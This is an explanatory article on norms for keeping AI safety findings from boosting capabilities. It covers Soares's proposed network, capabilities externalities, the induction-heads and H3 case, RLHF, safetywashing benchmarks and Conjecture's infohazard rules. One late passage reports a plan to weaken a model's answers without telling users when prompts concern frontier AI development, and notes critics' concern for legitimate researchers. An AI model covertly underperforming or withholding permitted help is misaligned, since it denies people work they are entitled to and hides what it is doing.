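# Cross-organisation norms against using AI safety research to advance AI capabilities

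## A network that shares safety findings and does not use them to build stronger AI

A cross-organisation norm against using AI safety research to advance AI capabilities is an understanding among researchers at different companies, universities and nonprofits that they will share what they learn about how AI systems work but not use it to build stronger ones. This is difficult because the same knowledge is often useful for both safety and capabilities. For example, a researcher who finds out why a model makes a certain kind of mistake can use the finding to predict when the model will be unsafe, but an engineer can also use it to build a better model.

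Nate Soares proposed a network of this kind in a short online post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). At the time, he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He described the network in two sentences and did not specify who would join, what exactly they would promise or how anyone would check.

### Safety research and its side effects

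Capabilities research is work whose aim or effect is to make AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train to the same level of ability. Safety research aims to make AI systems understandable, controllable or less harmful. A project can be both, because safety research that has either of those effects also counts as capabilities research, even if the researcher didn't intend it.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into four areas. Robustness work helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring work helps people notice misuse and hidden behaviour. Alignment work tries to make systems themselves less hazardous, for instance less dishonest or less inclined to seek power. Systemic safety work addresses risks in the wider setting, such as malicious applications of AI.

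Soares was writing about interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a trained neural network and why it gives the outputs it does. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts, so even its makers cannot tell how it reasons by reading the code. Some interpretability methods simply change one input at a time and compare how much each input affects the output. Others examine the network's internal mechanism. For example, researchers have trained a small network to add numbers modulo a prime (as on a clock face with a prime number of hours) and then worked out from its internal structure the procedure it had learned, which was not the one mathematicians use. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) explains that such work can help both safety and capabilities because models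 that people do not understand are riskier to rely on and harder to improve.

A capabilities externality is the gain in AI capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate it with a researcher who wants to improve model A's score on some measure of safety. The researcher might produce model B, which is safer by that measure and no more capable than A, or model C, which is equally an improvement on A by that measure but is also more capable in general, such as being more accurate on typical tasks or better at reasoning. The extra general capability in C is the externality.

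Safety research can easily increase a model's capabilities without researchers noticing. Work on truthfulness can do this, even though it sounds like a pure safety goal. A model can become more truthful by being more honest, by judging its own certainty better or by getting more answers right, and the last of these is a gain in capability. Training a model on human preferences can also make it more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that extra capability has mixed effects on safety and is not bad in itself, so model C's better safety score does not establish that overall risk has fallen.

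An infohazard is information that can cause harm by being known or spread, and in this field the word mostly means information that would speed up AI capabilities. *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* objects to that usage. A spoiler harms the person who hears it, whereas a trick for training better models does the hearer no harm and probably some good, but causes damage when many people know it. Some alignment researchers therefore use the term exfohazard for information that is harmless to the person who knows it but dangerous if widely known. People avoid spoilers out of self-interest, but someone at an AI company has every reason to want an exfohazard and use it, so containing one depends on people promising not to use or spread it.

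### Soares's argument

Soares has long supported interpretability in public, and he considers it some of the best research that many people can pursue step by step.

Soares then argues that a better understanding of modern AI systems could well help capabilities researchers make large improvements. If interpretability succeeds enough to make a strategic difference, he expects the field to start "stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us". The rest of his argument depends on that order, because researchers could keep publishing with a much better conscience if the safety benefits came first. He offers the order as a guess and does not argue for it, but there is some reason to believe it. An engineer may be able to improve a model using one isolated fact about it, while ruling out dangerous behaviour takes something closer to a complete account.

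In 2023 there was little evidence that interpretability research had led to better AI models. In the replies to Soares's post, one commenter knew of only two papers in which it had improved language models, both from the same lab within the previous few months. Another knew of no track record at all. The first commenter also relayed a reason to expect this to change. Apart from scale, most progress had seemed to come from people tinkering with model designs to see what worked. As models grow, each trial costs more, so researchers will look elsewhere for ideas, and interpretability is an obvious source.

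Soares concludes that interpretability researchers should keep their work closed insofar as it could significantly advance capabilities. He accepts that this has real drawbacks for research. He also grants that publishing could both bring powerful AI sooner and improve the odds that it goes well, though he suspects that in practice it does not.

The network would recover some of the progress lost when organisations keep their safety findings private. Interpretability teams at five organisations could build on each other's findings, while a capabilities team outside the network would still have no access to them. The network would still lose the contributions of people outside it, which one reply to the post argues are very large. The commenter thinks no single great insight will solve interpretability. They expect it to improve as cars and software libraries did, through thousands of users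 who complain, fix small things and add features, until everyone who trains a model has a good tool for looking inside it. The commenter would rather have such tools in five years, with capabilities six months further along, than have neither.

A closed network probably loses more with some kinds of findings than with others. Thirty people can share an idea about how models store facts with little loss, but a software package with only thirty users will improve slowly.

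Soares hedged the proposal considerably. He guessed that interpretability research in 2023 was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He thought the field's growth was important and expected closure to hinder it, so he saw private work as a step for later. He worried much more about openly published capabilities research, and wrote that anyone who wants people to keep AI insights quiet should start there. He left researchers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks themselves. His main aim in the post was to keep it acceptable to say that a trade-off exists.

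Some replies question the norm regardless of its timing. One commenter argued that any effective alignment research is capabilities research almost by definition, because being able to steer a strong system is itself a strong capability. The commenter's example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. To test whether a system's values survive that process, a researcher might run it in a small closed environment, and any technique that worked there would also work outside. If this were true without exception, a non-use norm would forbid members from applying their own safety work.

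The objection that safety research can't advance without also advancing capabilities is too strong as a general claim. Hendrycks and Mazeika report that methods for anomaly detection, which flag inputs unlike those a model was trained on, can improve without much change in the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. But detecting unusual inputs is an easier case than steering a powerful system, where the objection still has some force.

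Another commenter asked who would be left at the frontier if only the people who worry about alignment held back. The fastest-developing systems would then come from teams that prefer to share and expect greater capability to solve alignment automatically. This is a problem for any voluntary restraint, but a smaller one for Soares's network than for a general refusal to do capabilities research, because members would give up only one source of ideas.

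### Non-use and non-disclosure

Soares described the members' commitment first as not using their understanding to push the capabilities frontier, and later as not letting their insights push it. The second version is stricter, because other people could use a member's insights to push the frontier.

Such a network involves two separate promises. Members who make a non-use promise agree not to apply shared findings to capabilities research, while those who make a non-disclosure promise agree not to pass them to people outside a set group.

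In a hypothetical case, Ana, an interpretability researcher at one company, discovers that a fifth of the layers in a common type of model do almost nothing. She tells Ben, a member of the network who works for a rival. Ben tells nobody else, but he leaves those layers out of the next model he helps design, which is just as capable and much cheaper to train. Ben has broken the non-use promise, even though he kept the non-disclosure promise.

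Now suppose that Ben doesn't use Ana's discovery in his company's models but describes it in a conference talk. An engineer from a third company, who has promised nothing, hears the talk and builds the cheaper model. This time Ben has kept the non-use promise but broken the non-disclosure promise.

Soares's network needs its members to promise both non-use (not using shared findings to build stronger AI) and non-disclosure (not passing them outside the network). Non-use binds only the people who have promised it, so if a finding leaks, outsiders are free to use it. Non-disclosure without non-use could do harm among frontier labs, the companies that train some of the world's most capable AI models, because each lab would gain from the others' discoveries while only the public was kept from learning about them.

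Even so, people tend to propose secrecy first. One reply to Soares suggested that researchers "go dark" once they feel they are making progress, and then work only with people under non-disclosure agreements, either legally binding or on honour. Central lists of trusted people and organisations would support this, along with standard protocols for communication at different security levels and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The infohazard policy of the London company Conjecture and MIRI's closed research also dealt chiefly with who may learn a finding. Such restrictions are nearly enough for a small safety nonprofit, which has no large models to improve. They are less adequate for a member inside a frontier lab, whose close colleagues may be training the company's next model.

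### How the norm differs from a pause and from trade secrecy

The network proposal and other forms of restraint or secrecy differ in who may learn a safety finding and what a company may still do, though people sometimes confuse them.

| Arrangement | Who may learn the finding | May a participant use it to build stronger AI? | May a participant build stronger AI from other ideas? |
|---|---|---|---|
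| Network proposal | Members, at any organisation | No | Yes |
| Non-disclosure promise alone | Members, at any organisation | Yes | Yes |
| Pause in AI development | Anyone | Not during the pause | Not during the pause |
| Trade secrecy | The company's own staff | Yes | Yes |

A non-use norm restricts one source of ideas, while a pause restricts how far companies may strengthen their models, wherever the ideas come from. A company could fully comply with a non-use norm and still train a much larger model every year. The 2026 calls to slow AI development concern the pace of development. They include a petition by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

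A company keeps a trade secret from competitors because it profits from being the only one to use the information. Members of the network would instead share their findings with competitors' safety researchers and give up the profit from using those findings themselves. The two practices can look alike from outside, since both leave research unpublished, and a company could present commercial secrecy as a safety measure. A useful test is whether the company's own capabilities teams may use the finding. If they may, the secrecy protects a commercial advantage, even if it also serves other purposes.

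### Whether such a network exists

The closest working arrangement is an agreement that the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards); threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

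The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members have shared such information through a secure and confidential exchange that protects intellectual property. This confidentiality resembles the non-disclosure half of Soares's idea. The Forum's public description of the agreement includes no promise about how members will use the information, although the agreement itself may include one. The information also differs, because a collection of jailbreaks is mainly useful for defending a model, whereas Soares had in mind insights into how models work, which are much more useful for building the next one.

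More recently, three of the largest developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hoped to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was discussing safety with the other two companies in September 2026, but it mentions no commitment about the use of one another's findings. Common safety standards would not by themselves commit the companies to avoid using those findings to build stronger AI.

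A brief web search found no network whose members explicitly promise not to use shared safety findings to build stronger AI. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a dozen researchers who trust one another could keep such a promise for years without announcing it.

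## Judging whether a safety finding could make AI more capable

A network like the one Soares proposed has to decide which findings its non-use promise covers. Most safety research is of little use to a capabilities team, so a promise covering every result would burden members for small gain. Members need a way to recognise the findings that would be useful to such a team, preferably before sharing them.

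Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decides case by case which research to publish. In 2023 a reader of its public statement on safety asked which research it considered safe to publish, and a staff member replied that no area is automatically safe. The company weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and sends difficult cases to a formal infohazard review. The staff member thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considers safe, so outsiders know that a procedure exists but can't copy it or check its decisions.

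Two alignment researchers published more practical advice the same year on whether to release interpretability work. They thought there was no general answer and that the decision depends on how easily a finding advances alignment compared with capabilities. They recommended showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. Conjecture, by contrast, kept a list of topics that its staff should presume hazardous.

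### Five questions about a finding

The 2023 advice and Anthropic's reply can be turned into a procedure of five questions.

1. What would the finding let a capabilities team do? It might contain an improvement that is ready to use, like Ana's discovery that a fifth of a model's layers do almost nothing. It might only suggest an idea for a new design. It might also be a tool that shows engineers sooner whether a round of training has worked, so that they can try more variations in the same time.

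2. How many steps away is that gain? Ben could use Ana's discovery in one step, by leaving out the layers. A new account of how models store facts might take a year of further experiments to exploit, and most such attempts fail. But distance only lowers the chance of a gain, not its size. The 2023 advice ranks foundational insights as the most dangerous kind, because they can change how everyone designs or trains models. It ranks probes lower (small detectors that read one property from a network's internal activity), and one more example of a known mechanism lowest of all.

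3. Is the finding already public? If it is, keeping it quiet achieves little, and a non-use promise would only handicap the people who made it. If it isn't, publication is close to irreversible. Even if every copy disappeared from the internet, someone who remembered the method could rebuild it.

4. How much does it help safety? Other researchers can build on a published finding and correct its errors, and newcomers can enter the field through it. These benefits are large for a result that changes what safety researchers do next, and small for one that they would merely find interesting.

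5. Who would read it? A private document may reach ten people, a specialist forum some thousands, and a major machine-learning conference a much larger crowd in which few people work on alignment. The author doesn't fully control this, since a forum post that spreads on social media can reach the conference crowd within a day.

Most findings have little effect on safety or capabilities, but a few have a very large effect, so a researcher should not simply average the answers. Someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned very little about the risk of publishing a sixth, major one.

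Some interpretability researchers argue that if publishing a result would do net harm, its author should usually have picked another project. They think the field should worry more about which research it admires than about who may read it. They also tell beginners not to worry, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to advance capabilities by accident. Picking another project is sensible when the danger is visible at the start, but researchers often can't see it that early.

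### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

The usual example of interpretability research that helped capabilities began with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study of how language models learn from the text in their prompts. The paper examined Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all well-known chatbots. A Transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and contains many attention heads, components that let it use information from earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.

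An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and "Mrs" appears again a page later. An attention head in an early layer has already marked each token with information about the token before it, so "Okafor" is marked as following "Mrs". The induction head, in a later layer, uses that mark to find "Okafor" and make it a more likely next word. This works even for names that were not in the model's training data.

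Olsson and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. They studied 34 Transformers and disabled individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as a sudden jump in in-context learning. When the researchers changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the jump moved too. They had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models but mostly correlational evidence for large models, and they called their overall case preliminary and indirect.

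Their motive was safety. They hoped that understanding the internal structures that produce a model's outputs would let people deal with safety problems systematically. They also thought a sudden jump in ability was worth studying because dangerous behaviour might appear just as suddenly.

Less than ten months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues used the finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) to design an alternative to the Transformer. A Transformer's attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead carry a running summary forward from token to token, so their computation grows only slightly faster than the length, but they had been worse at language.

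To find out what state space models lacked, Fu and colleagues used two small tasks from the work on induction heads. In the first, a model reads a string of symbols and must recall which symbol followed a special marker. In the second, called associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must answer "2" when it next sees "a". A two-layer attention model solved both perfectly. On the marker task, the two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%, while guessing would score 5%.

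The failures suggested that two abilities were missing: remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens across a text. Fu and colleagues built a layer, H3, to supply them. One part keeps a short record of recent tokens, another stores a chosen token for the rest of the text, and the layer compares tokens by multiplying the two parts' signals. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks.

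H3, the new layer, also predicted ordinary text better than the two older state space models, and closed most of the gap between them and a Transformer. At about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), H3 had a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.0 for the better of the older models and 20.6 for the Transformer. Lower perplexity means a model predicts the next word better.

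Induction heads contributed less to the headline result. H3 combined with two attention layers scored 19.6, beating the Transformer, but the older state space model with two attention layers did nearly as well, at 19.8. Most of the improvement over the Transformer therefore came from mixing the two kinds of layer. The paper's faster method for running such models on graphics chips was separate engineering work.

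The Stanford group behind H3 followed it in 2023 with Hyena, which replaced attention with long convolutions, a kind of running filter over the text. The group wrote that the work would not have been possible without research on the mechanisms of Transformers, and named Olsson and colleagues among its inspirations. It also used small artificial tasks, which *LOLAMEME* (2024) lists as associative recall, majority, counting, arithmetic and learning functions from examples.

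Neither design displaced the Transformer, but later models built on both. H3's layer was a starting point for Mamba, a state space model released in December 2023 that shares an author with H3. By 2025, companies including Nvidia and IBM had released language models that combine Mamba-type layers with attention. Hyena's successors did best in biology, where the Arc Institute's Evo models use them to process very long stretches of DNA. Frontier labs mostly keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of this work their models contain.

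The induction-heads paper would probably have passed a review on the five questions in early 2022, because it contained no improvement to any model and several uncertain steps lay between it and a better design. Associative recall was an older test, so the H3 team might have found the same weakness without Anthropic's help. The case still supports part of Soares's argument. Olsson and colleagues needed six lines of evidence to make a cautious claim about large models, and a safety engineer would need more than that before relying on it, whereas the H3 team needed only a good hint about what to test.

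### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a much bigger case. People compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the first model to give answers the second scores highly.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, used reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. Nobody had to write down exactly what a good backflip is. This mattered for safety because people often can't specify what they want from an AI system either, and a system that pursues a bad specification may do harm. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter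 GPT-3. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used the same approach.

Christiano defended research on RLHF in early 2023. He regarded RLHF as the simplest plausible way to align a system, and expected it to fail once people could no longer judge the system's actions. He argued that researchers had to get RLHF working before they could study that failure and build something better, such as methods in which AI helps people to judge. He thought the research had little effect on the speed of AI progress, because companies could have made useful assistants by other means, such as training models to imitate well-written answers. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable the models already were and led to a more abrupt jump later, when someone found out. He did not claim that all further work on RLHF was good for safety.

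His critics replied that he underestimated the harm. They argued that RLHF made chatbots pleasant to use, which helped turn a research product into a commercial race, and that the money and attention that followed sped up AI far more than the technique itself did. Some added that RLHF teaches models to look well behaved, which could hide problems instead of solving them.

The disagreement is mostly about what would have happened otherwise, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's own tests partly support Christiano, since training on written examples had already made GPT-3's answers more popular before training on human comparisons improved them further. But launching a product a year earlier can change what a company's competitors do, and tests of answer quality don't measure that effect.

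Hendrycks and Mazeika make a narrower complaint about which preferences a model learns. They argue that users prefer smarter models, and would have models learn more lasting values, such as the worth of friendship and knowledge, instead of ratings of summaries and code, so that general ability improves less. Anthropic, by contrast, counts RLHF as safety research, although it also has commercial value.

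In 2017 a reviewer could have seen that RLHF was useful for capabilities, because it trained agents to perform tasks. They would have had much more trouble foreseeing that its main use would be in chatbots, or how many people would want one. The five questions cover a finding's technical uses, but RLHF's largest side effect was commercial.

### Measuring the side effect

Researchers can measure part of a capabilities externality by experiment. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose measuring how much a new safety method improves a stated safety goal, such as resistance to attacks, and how much it changes an indicator of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari games. If the method improves the safety goal without changing the capability indicator, it can reasonably be considered purely safety research.

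They reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study the problems of advanced systems. They reply that plenty of neglected problems don't require it, and that the rest of the field will build the stronger systems anyway.

This test works for methods that change a model but is nearly useless for findings that only describe one. Olsson and colleagues did not change any model's capabilities, so their paper would have had a measured externality of zero, even though the H3 team later used it.

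A second approach looks at the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers use to measure safety progress. If more capable models automatically score higher on a safety benchmark, a developer can build a more capable model and present the higher score as a safety improvement. This practice is known as safetywashing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how many benchmarks allow it.

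They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, gave the weighted mix of these scores that varied most between models. This mix accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, and −100% means they are in reverse order. On every safety benchmark a higher score means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse.

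| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation, by standards close to human preference | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Users' votes between two chatbots | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
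| Refusing human-written jailbreaks | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the general tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. They found it hard to predict by argument which benchmarks would do so, and recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with general capability.

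Sometimes the choice of formula decides the result. A model is well calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Let c be the model's confidence and p the share of its answers at that confidence that are correct. A common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two averages:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the sum of two averages. Only the first measures calibration, and the second shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is right 95% of the time and always states 95%, yet their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the first average,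 had a correlation of 20.1%.

A high correlation mainly shows that more capable models score higher on a supposed safety test, not that safety research makes models more capable. The MT-Bench figure, for instance, supports the claim that people prefer smarter models, but it doesn't measure how much smarter RLHF made them. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability because it lacked established benchmarks, so their study offers little evidence about the research that worried Soares.

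Their account of how researchers treat benchmarks is more directly relevant to a voluntary norm. Early work on image recognition in poor conditions used measures that corrected for a model's general accuracy, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers only as a point of comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure. These norms had no members, explicit promises or penalties, and people ignored them when a better-looking score was available.

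More recent studies suggest that the measurements are less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks). One benchmark, R-Judge, checks whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. When they scored it by average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, its correlation with a general knowledge exam was 0.71. When they counted only how often a model correctly cleared the safe records, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 with their first nine models. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, which is enough to trust a correlation of 0.8 but not to distinguish one of 0.3 from zero.

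*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing often rank models quite differently. It also found that accuracy on BBQ, which developers often report as their only measure of bias, tracks tests of reasoning better than other tests of bias. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused nine benchmarks that Ren and colleagues had found not to track capability. Apart from three jailbreak tests, many of them hardly correlated with one another.

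A low correlation with capability therefore doesn't make a benchmark a good measure of safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality, which is good evidence that stronger models are not automatically safer. A network that wanted to score its findings on both scales would still have to decide which safety tests to trust, and researchers did not agree on that in 2026.

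### Asking experts

A group can ask informed people for their judgement when measurement fails. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, tried this in 2023 before it offered grants for better tests of what language models can do. Governments and the public can learn about dangers from such tests, but investors can also use them to see what is profitable, and engineers can use them to compare designs.

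The programme officer in charge expected the grants to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits would outweigh this. She worried about the unilateralist's curse, in which many people could each take a risky step alone and the most optimistic one takes it, even if most of the others think it harmful. She therefore wrote to 47 senior people who had worked full-time for years on extreme risks from AI, and 30 replied. Twenty-five were positive about the grants or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Their first instincts were less settled, with 16 in favour and 11 torn.

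The survey question was whether the project would do more good than harm overall, not whether the grants would speed AI up, which the letter presented as likely. One reader of the results objected that an independent party should have run the survey, because the officer had a lot of influence over funding in the field, had chosen the recipients and could see how each person answered. These are good reasons to discount the size of the majority, but probably not to conclude that an independent survey would have reversed it.

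Soares, who was among those with no idea, wrote that he would feel better about the plan if he expected it to help more, and that he feared capability tests would give a false sense of security. He doubted the benefit at least as much as he feared the acceleration, and a review that looked only for infohazards would have missed that doubt. A respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025) worried instead that the safety benefits of research that forecasts new capabilities could be offset by the dual-use advances it would make possible.

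A network could poll its members about borderline findings in the same way. It would have to describe each finding in enough detail for them to judge it, so more people would see the finding before anyone had decided that sharing it was safe.

### Whether understanding and capability can be separated

People who read the same cases disagree about interpretability, and the dispute has two main positions.

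One alignment researcher thinks that understanding a network and being able to improve it take the same knowledge. On this view, to be confident that a model isn't deceiving anyone, people may need to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Anyone who knew that much could probably also build far better models than today's, which engineers found largely by educated guesswork. If this is right, the fact that interpretability research hadn't made models more capable by 2023 would not be reassuring, because it would mean the research had also taught people too little to make models safe.

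The opposing view is that very few researchers do interpretability and a great many work on capabilities, so a published insight adds much more to what interpretability researchers know than to the ideas capabilities researchers are already trying. On this view, improving a network is hard even for people who attempt it directly, so research with another aim will rarely improve one by accident. Open publication also attracts academics who would otherwise have worked on capabilities.

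Critics of this second view point out that the large group also reads safety research. Anthropic published the most interpretability research in 2023 and was also building frontier models, so the researchers' own colleagues were among the people best placed to use their findings.

The argument from numbers is a good reason to spread most interpretability findings, but a weaker reason to publish them. In a small field, a private network could reach a good share of the people who would use a finding, without informing the large group. Open publication has a clearer advantage in recruiting new people to the field.

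The record since 2023 gives some support to the first view. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field against the charge that it never improves models. He cites a better image classifier from 2013, improvements to image-recognising Transformers, H3, and a later design called BASED. He was less satisfied with the field's results on safety, and in August 2025 he could not point to a success story there. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering to its users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody found the cause by looking inside the network.

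Soares feared this order of events, in which capability gains come first. However, Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal studies of attention by engineers whose aim was always a better model. If we count only research done for safety, the list of gains is much shorter. In 2023 sceptics also argued that most clever changes to network design stop helping as models grow, and the modest success of H3 and Hyena fits that expectation fairly well.

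Jailbreak resistance, like anomaly detection, is a safety goal outside interpretability that can advance separately from capability. Ren and colleagues found that it did not rise with general capability among the models they tested, so progress there must come from something other than making models smarter. The risk also varies within interpretability. One researcher recommends studying models' values instead of their general workings, arguing that a broad search mostly turns up facts that are useful for capabilities. The researcher's example is activation addition, which steers a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity while it runs. Others reply that targeted work can only deal with problems people already know about, and that general understanding may reveal others.

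AI companies already have to make such distinctions. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research exempts safety work, so someone has to classify each project. In June 2026 the company also planned to weaken its Fable model's answers, without telling the user, when a prompt seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics feared that this would also hinder academics who test models or do AI research in the public interest. A filter that sorts requests by topic has trouble distinguishing these academics from competitors, because both groups ask many of the same questions.

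## Writing the promise and the rules for sharing

Members of a network who can recognise a finding that would help a capabilities team still have to agree on who may hear about it and what they may do with it. Soares left both questions open. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* had already set detailed rules on who may hear a finding. The company published the policy in July 2022, partly so that other organisations could adopt compatible rules. It expected two organisations to talk more freely if both knew in advance what they could pass on and to whom.

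To see how such rules work, suppose Ruth leads an interpretability team at a small nonprofit. Her team finds a signal in a network's internal activity that shows, during training, which examples the network has already learned. Safety researchers could use the signal to trace which examples taught a model a bad habit. Engineers could use it to skip examples the network has already learned, which would cut the computation needed for training by 5%. On a $200 million training run, a company could save $10 million, or spend the full amount and get the equivalent of about 5.3% more training.

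### Conjecture's rules for keeping secrets

The policy covers Conjecture's employees, interns and collaborators. It concerns only information that would directly advance artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people), so news that would merely embarrass the company falls outside it. Conjecture presumes that five things are hazardous to let out:

1. Code that trains networks faster.
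2. A new technique that trains networks faster.
3. A specific new theory that leads to such techniques.
4. The fact that Conjecture has used, built or deployed an already published technique to train networks faster.
5. The fact that Conjecture is interested in using such a published technique.

Ruth's signal is plainly a new technique for faster training. If her team had found only a theory of why networks stop learning from some examples, the presumption would probably still apply. The two items about published techniques don't protect new knowledge. Conjecture included them because people pay more attention to a method once they hear a serious lab is interested in it.

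All five examples are about the speed of training. A finding that made a model reason better with the same amount of training would match none of them, so staff would have to judge it themselves. One reader complained that the document describes a process but gives little help in deciding whether a particular idea is hazardous.

Every project has one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before more people may know |
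|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals, at any organisation | To make it private: every project member and the coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as all of Conjecture or another alignment group | To make it public: every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody |

Where possible, Conjecture assigns a level to a whole project or code repository instead of a single idea, because people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. As a result, some harmless material becomes secret too. Each secret or private project has an access document, which lists who knows about it and which details they may share more widely. If Ruth's nonprofit adopted these rules, her whole project would start as secret, including the harmless work on tracing bad habits. Her team could then agree in writing to release the tracing results to a wider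 group and withhold the part about cheaper training.

An infohazard coordinator has access to every secret and private project. At Conjecture this was the chief executive, Connor Leahy. The coordinator and the project's leader choose each new project's secrecy level together. Anyone may ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. Moving something from public back to secret is possible but discouraged, since people may already have copies and trying to hide it can draw attention to it.

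Suppose Ruth wants to tell Dev, a safety researcher at a frontier lab, about the signal. She first informs everyone who already knows about it and gives them a chance to object. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. Even if everyone agrees, the coordinator can veto Dev, but is supposed to do so only because of private information about him. If Dev is approved, Ruth explains the signal to him in person, because Conjecture prefers to keep secrets out of writing.

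When two organisations work together on a secret, each one's coordinator gets access to it. The organisations must also choose at least one person they both trust to decide whether its level should change. This makes sense between small alignment groups, but it would be risky at Dev's company. If the coordinator there were the chief executive, as at Conjecture, Ruth's signal would go to the person with the most to gain from cheaper training. A network that includes frontier labs would need coordinators who aren't responsible for building models.

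Conjecture dismisses anyone who leaks a secret intentionally, including senior leaders. The coordinator decides whether a leak was intentional, and the people who share the secret can see how the decision was made. If the chief executive is the suspect, another leader decides. Conjecture asks staff to sign non-disclosure agreements that repeat the policy, but it treats honest mistakes leniently so that people report them quickly. It cannot dismiss another organisation's employees, so between organisations it relied mostly on reputation, which it thought was enough because alignment was a small field in 2022.

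These rules all concern disclosure. None of the published ones restricts what Conjecture itself may do with a finding, and the two items about published techniques even allow for the possibility that Conjecture is using those techniques to train networks faster. In *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), Conjecture separately committed not to build models beyond the state of the art for its products. That commitment limits how strong the models may be but not which ideas go into them. Conjecture could have used a signal like Ruth's to train a medium-sized model more cheaply without breaking either the disclosure rules or this commitment.

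### Delay and concentrated power

The most detailed objections came from a reader at Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum where Conjecture posted the policy. The reader worried that every member of a secret project had to agree before it could move from secret to private, and preferred to make one person responsible for the decision. Another reader pointed out that the rule makes a secret harder to release as more people learn it, even though widely known secrets are usually the least worth keeping.

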